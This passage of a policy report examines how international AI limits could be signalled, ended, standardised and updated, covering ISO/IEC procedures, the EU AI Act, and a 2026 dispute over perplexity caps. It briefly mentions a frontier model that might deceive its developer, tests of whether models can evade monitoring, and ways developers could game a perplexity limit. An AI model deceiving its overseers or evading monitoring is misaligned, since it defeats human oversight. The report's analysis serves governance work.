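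Under another option, which Patell and Guest call restraint, the United States would keep its lead but convince others that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This should appeal to an administration that refuses to give up first place. It would also make an agreement easier for China to accept, because being second is less dangerous when the leader cannot or will not exploit its position.

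The difficulty is that an aggressive leader would make the same promises as a restrained one. Suppose an aggressive government values the use of a decisive lead at 100. It can try to reassure others with several kinds of costly signal:

- **Sunk costs.** It spends 20 now, whatever it does later. An aggressive government pays gladly, since the 20 buys it time to win.
- **Installment costs.** It spends the 20 over several years, again whatever it does, so the signal fails for the same reason.
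- **Tied hands.** It loses 20 in reputation if it breaks its promise. That still leaves it 80 ahead.
- **Reducible costs.** It places assets worth 120 with a third party and gets them back only if it keeps its promise. Now breaking the promise leaves it 20 worse off.

Only the last signal works with these numbers, because the penalty is larger than the prize. Patell and Guest consider such deposits among the more promising signals, but they identify two problems with them. A country with powerful AI might become so rich that it no longer cared about the deposit. Its intentions could also change, through an election or the experience of having so much power, so a sincere promise by one president is limited evidence of what the next will do.

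Some proposed measures would make an attack impossible rather than expensive, such as AI systems that refuse to help threaten another country's survival even when their own government orders it. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Other countries would need to verify that the known systems would refuse and that no secret systems existed. A system that refused such orders might still help build a successor without the restriction or invent a weapon that works without AI.

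American developers could adopt a weaker version sooner by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. Users may be able to get around the instruction, so it would be a signal rather than a guarantee. Patell and Guest think that no such measure would be enough alone, but that several, combined with regular diplomacy, might be.

The case for optimism is that a rival is unsure about several things at once. Chinese leaders might see a 50% chance that a decisive lead is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use that lead against them. Together these make a 12.5% chance of disaster. If they would take drastic action only above 10%, the United States doesn't have to win their complete trust, because reducing the last figure from 50% to 35% would bring the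 total below 9%.

However, assurances of restraint do not prevent accidents. A country leading in AI could sincerely renounce conquest and still lose control of its systems, so assurances can accompany limits on development but cannot replace them.

### Agreeing on how the limits end

A government may accept a limit more readily if it knows when the limit will loosen. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer and found that none specified when it would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly covered early withdrawal by members. This gap is serious for AI because a permanent limit would also mean losing the benefits of more capable systems.

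Finke assumes an agreement between China and the NATO countries that caps the computing power used in a training run, and compares conditions for raising the cap. A good condition would track the real risk, be easy to verify, leave governments enough control over their own affairs and have worked before.

| Condition | Tracks the risk | Verifiable | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
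| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

No single condition does well on everything, so Finke combines several. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the deadline, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

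A known end date weakens compliance even before the agreement ends. In the final year, a government in the model gains 24.5 by cheating and loses nothing later. Governments can foresee this, so cheating becomes more tempting the year before as well. The prospect of renewal reduces that temptation. If δ is 0.9 and cheating would prevent renewal, an 11% chance of indefinite renewal is enough to keep a government compliant in the fifth year. If renewal adds only two years, the chance has to be about 58%. A longer extension would therefore make Finke's plan more stable, though governments might be more hesitant to sign it.

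Finke would also let a member withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement suddenly began to catch up, members could leave in time to stay ahead. If there were no such country, Finke would omit the clause, because governments have used withdrawal clauses controversially. North Korea, for example, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still don't accept that it left.

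Four months' notice of withdrawal would protect the United States better than China. Whichever country left, the other would have four months to respond, but the United States would start ahead. A longer notice period would reduce this difference, as would raising the cap in small steps, so that the country with more chips could not pull far ahead as soon as a limit ended.

The Washington Naval Treaty had an exit rule that could help with enforcement. Any member could withdraw on two years' notice without giving a reason, but its withdrawal ended the treaty for everyone. Such a clause makes the threat that one departure would end the agreement more credible than it is in the AI model, though the remaining members could still negotiate a new one. If the agreement included only two great powers, the remaining members would probably have little reason to do so, since neither power would want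 to be the only one bound.

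## How the standard is written, set and updated

A treaty can require its members to test frontier models before release, but somebody has to define what counts as a test and which results are good enough. Governments usually leave much of this work to standards bodies, whose procedures affect how strict the rule is and how soon it is ready.

### From proposal to published standard

ISO and IEC write AI standards in a joint committee where each country has one vote. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford study from 2025 based on 50 interviews with standards experts, put its membership at 45 participating countries and 25 observers. A standard normally goes through five steps:

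1. A member proposes it. Work begins if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and at least five promise to send experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes a draft.
3. The committee comments on the draft until its leaders judge that it has reached consensus, meaning that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. Consensus does not require unanimity.
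4. National bodies have twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. If the committee then makes technical changes, members vote again on the final text before ISO and IEC publish it.

If all 45 participating countries voted and nobody else did, 12 votes against would stop a draft. The whole process takes 18 to 36 months. Faster tracks let an outside group submit a finished text, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that companies can capture a process more easily when it gets less scrutiny.

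### How a voluntary standard gains force

The EU gives voluntary standards legal effect. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a "harmonised standard" that spells out a law's requirements. If the Commission accepts the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and regulators must then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. A company may use another method but must show that it is adequate.

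The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that delayed drafts could skip the final vote if they passed the earlier one, but most standards were still unfinished when the EU postponed the high-risk duties. CEN and CENELEC could not simply copy the international texts, because ISO defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights. Roberts and Ziosi report that Europe will adopt some ISO/IEC standards directly but that others were inadequate for the Act.

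#### Trade law

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. In 2002 Peru won a case under this rule against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for one species although an international food standard let sellers use it for other species with a qualifying label.

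The obligation has limited force for AI. The agreement covers goods, but a model that customers use over the internet is probably a service. Roberts and Ziosi add that the exceptions are broad and that countries' rules diverge in practice. More importantly, a government with no AI rules does not breach the obligation, while one whose rules go beyond the international standard may have to defend them. The WTO route can therefore make national rules more alike, but it does not stop a race to the bottom.

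#### Buyers and insurers

Large customers can also impose a standard by refusing to buy from suppliers without a certificate. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work well for general-purpose AI, because its customers are spread across industries and few are big enough to dictate terms. Developers also change their models often, so a certificate for one model soon loses its value and certifying the organisation may be more useful.

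Insurers have an interest in preventing accidents they would have to pay for. In 1894 American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment. Insurers could back similar testing for ordinary AI failures, but they can also decline to cover them. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. No insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, so premiums give developers little reason to prevent one.

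### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The best-known international AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation keeps control of its AI. To comply, an organisation must:

- set an AI policy and decide who is responsible for what;
- assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society;
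- consider a list of 38 controls, on matters such as data, documentation and suppliers, and justify leaving any of them out;
- audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct faults.

Outside auditors can certify the organisation, usually for three years with annual checks. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

The organisation adopting the standard decides how much risk is acceptable. The standard does not specify which dangerous capabilities a frontier developer must test for, how well it must protect its model weights from theft, or when it must hold a model back, so a reckless developer with good paperwork could pass. This makes the standard easy to adopt, since it barely slows anyone down, but leaves the stringency s of the four-government model unspecified. A government that required the standard would give inspectors records to check and managers to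 question, but it would still have to set the minimum itself.

### Who should write rules for the frontier

Roberts and Ziosi argue that ISO and similar bodies should handle "trailing-edge" issues, on which experts largely agree, and leave "leading-edge" ones to faster partners such as AI safety institutes and industry consortia. A standard might require developers to evaluate their models for certain dangers, and a partner would supply the tests and replace them as models improve.

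Their case rests on uneven participation as well as speed. Several frontier developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the committees. Some older technology companies had placed experts on several national committees, which gave those companies influence over more than one country's vote. One interviewee contrasted company representatives who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil-society experts who struggle to find five. Bringing in more people slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that were nearly settled.

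The study was about bias in language models, an area where national laws conflict. One interviewee said that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to apply in Britain. Countries probably disagree less about whether a model should help someone make a nerve agent, so they may reach consensus on dangerous capabilities more easily. That would still take years, and tests for these capabilities quickly become outdated.

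Cihon was more hopeful in 2019. He argued that AI developers should take part in the established bodies, because those bodies could bring experts from rival countries to agreement, and trade and national law would spread the resulting standards. He also suggested that developers work on standards elsewhere in parallel, so his view partly overlaps with Roberts and Ziosi's. But Roberts and Ziosi, writing later, could see that many frontier developers had not taken part in the established bodies.

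*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes that the institutes help develop these standards, because they combine technical expertise with the standing of a government body. It suggests working on several tracks: among the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, between those countries and China, and worldwide. The Seoul signatories, as the smallest group, would be quickest, but trade law might not recognise their standards. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from a body open to all WTO members.

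The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already works somewhat like a faster companion to a formal standard. Independent experts wrote it in under ten months, and developers can use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Most leading American developers signed it in 2025, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The drafters had an advantage over ISO because the AI Act had already made the underlying duties compulsory.

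### Why consensus settles low

A committee that needs consensus tends to settle on what its least willing member will accept. Suppose three governments in the four-government model want a common rule of 8, while the fourth doubts that the rules do much good (b = 1, k = 0) and wants 4. The fourth would accept anything up to 7 rather than have no rule. But if it can block the draft, it has a reason to insist on 4, and the others have a reason to give in because they prefer 4 to no rule.

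The three governments would win under ISO's voting rules, because one vote against out of four does not exceed the limit of a quarter. They could publish a standard of 8, but the fourth government would not write it into law, because a rule of 8 is worth 0 to it and no rule is worth 3.5. Majority voting can therefore produce a strict standard that does not become a common rule. If all four have to be bound, and nobody compensates the fourth, the level can't exceed 7.

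A graded standard, in which governments choose only the level, has a precedent in engineering. IEC 61508, a standard for safety systems in factories and machinery, has four levels. For systems in continuous use, the lowest requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and the highest fewer than one per 100 million. A regulator or customer decides which level a machine needs. Engineers can estimate how often a valve or sensor fails, but they have no comparable failure rate for a frontier model that might deceive its developer.

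### When a low floor makes a product less safe

Laufer and colleagues show that a weak standard can be worse than none if it applies to the wrong party. In their model, one company builds an AI system and another adapts it. The regulator first sets minimum levels of safety, then the builder invests, and the adapter moves last. Either company can drop out if it would lose money, and both then get nothing.

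Suppose they split the revenue evenly. Each company then earns half the product's final level of safety, minus the square of whatever safety it contributed itself. The formulas in the paper give these results:

| Minimum level | Safety of the product | Builder earns | Adapter earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the adapter | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 for the adapter | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
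| 1 for the adapter | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the builder | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the builder, 1 for the adapter | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no rule, the builder invests 0.25 because the adapter will add only 0.25 whatever the builder does. If a rule sets a minimum of 0.4 for the adapter, the builder can invest nothing, knowing that the adapter must reach 0.4 by itself and will still make a small profit. The builder then earns 0.20, slightly more than before, and the product is less safe than it was without regulation.

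This happens at any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the builder does better by investing as before, so the rule has no effect. Above it, safety improves, but if the rule covers only the adapter, the builder takes all the gains. Only the last rule in the table leaves both companies better off, so it is the only one they would both ask for. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule of this kind backfires. They also find the effect in simulations where the companies invest in performance as well as safety.

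The result matters for international standards because most countries import their frontier models. They can easily regulate the local hospital or bank that uses a model but have little power over its foreign developer. A low standard that applied only to users would resemble the case in the second row of the table. However, the effect depends on developers investing in safety because customers pay for it. Developers may already invest little in preventing risks that fall mostly on outsiders, such as those from a stolen model, so a low standard for users would reduce that investment by less.

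### Too strict, or strict about the wrong thing

A common rule can also be too strict, as any rule above 15 is in the four-government model. A single worldwide rule removes the comparison that would reveal a mistake. If every country requires a useless test, there are no companies elsewhere doing without it to show that it is unnecessary.

Market power can spread a poor standard as well as a good one, as California's furniture rules show. From 1975 the state required the foam inside furniture to resist a small open flame for twelve seconds. Manufacturers passed the test by adding flame-retardant chemicals, and many sold the same furniture across the country. Researchers later linked some of the chemicals to health problems and found that they did little to stop real fires, which usually start in the fabric. California replaced the test in 2013, after nearly four decades.

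A standard that sets a goal and leaves the method open avoids some of this danger, but someone must then be able to measure whether a developer has met the goal.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 the two leading American developers argued publicly about such a measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. This idea underlies OpenAI's call for shared limits.

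Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and if it gives one in two, its perplexity is 2. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. A lower loss means better predictions. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

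Alongside the proposal, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. A limit set 0.156 below the best model's loss would take about seven years to reach at the old pace and one year at the new pace.

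Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it does not capture reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers behind this objection, including scores from Anthropic's version of an index that summarises general capability.

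| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the reply that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

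In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 reasoning models. At a constant perplexity, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Halving it would still slow progress far more than any existing rule does.

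*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates how a developer could game such a limit. A model that gives every word containing the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle with an unusual way of splitting text into units or a training goal other than predicting the next word. Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would store up unused discoveries, which could produce a sudden jump if the limit ended. They would still welcome the limit if an independent party administered it.

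Companies' scores are also hard to compare because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they vary with the data and how the text is split. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. An independent body could build a shared test set, as Larsen and colleagues suggest, but would have to keep it secret so that nobody trained on it.

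Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than they seem to. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and proposed using it alongside other measurements. Kaplan supports publishing loss figures and would add a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan is right that perplexity alone would be a poor limit, but each added measure gives governments another number to negotiate, and each government can haggle over whichever one suits its own developers.

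### Keeping the rule current

Any numerical threshold in a standard goes out of date. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that McCandlish said the threshold could miss strong models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

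Standards and treaties deal with this in several ways.

| Method | How the rule changes | If nobody can agree |
|---|---|---|
| ISO standards | National bodies review them at least every five years | The old text stays |
| SB 53 | A state agency recommends updates each year and the legislature decides | The old text stays |
| Computing threshold in the EU's AI Act | The Commission changes it unless Parliament or the Council objects | The old number stays |
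| Montreal Protocol | A two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals already covered, which binds everyone | The old limit stays |
| International ship safety rules | An adopted amendment takes effect unless enough members object | The amendment applies |
| Formula | The number changes on a set date | The new number applies |

Five years between reviews is too long for AI. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Parshall estimates, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, and a fixed threshold will be 243 times too high. A formula could divide the threshold by three every year. If efficiency only doubled each year, the formula's threshold would be about 8 times too low after five years, while a fixed one would be 32 times too high. If efficiency grew fivefold each year, the formula's threshold would be about 13 times too high,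 and a fixed one 3,125 times too high.

But a formula can only change the number, not replace computing power with a better measure, and McCandlish argues that computing power is a poorer guide to progress than outsiders assume. Replacing the measure takes a review, and every review gives companies and reluctant governments another chance to weaken the rule. The Montreal Protocol has separate procedures for changing limits and changing what they cover. Members can tighten existing limits by a vote that binds everyone after six months, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country must ratify.

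What happens to the number when a review fails matters most if members decide by consensus, because any one of them can then block a change to the default. If the default is to keep the old number, a government that wants laxer rules only has to block each update while algorithms improve, but if the default is to tighten the number automatically, that government has to persuade all the others to stop the tightening.
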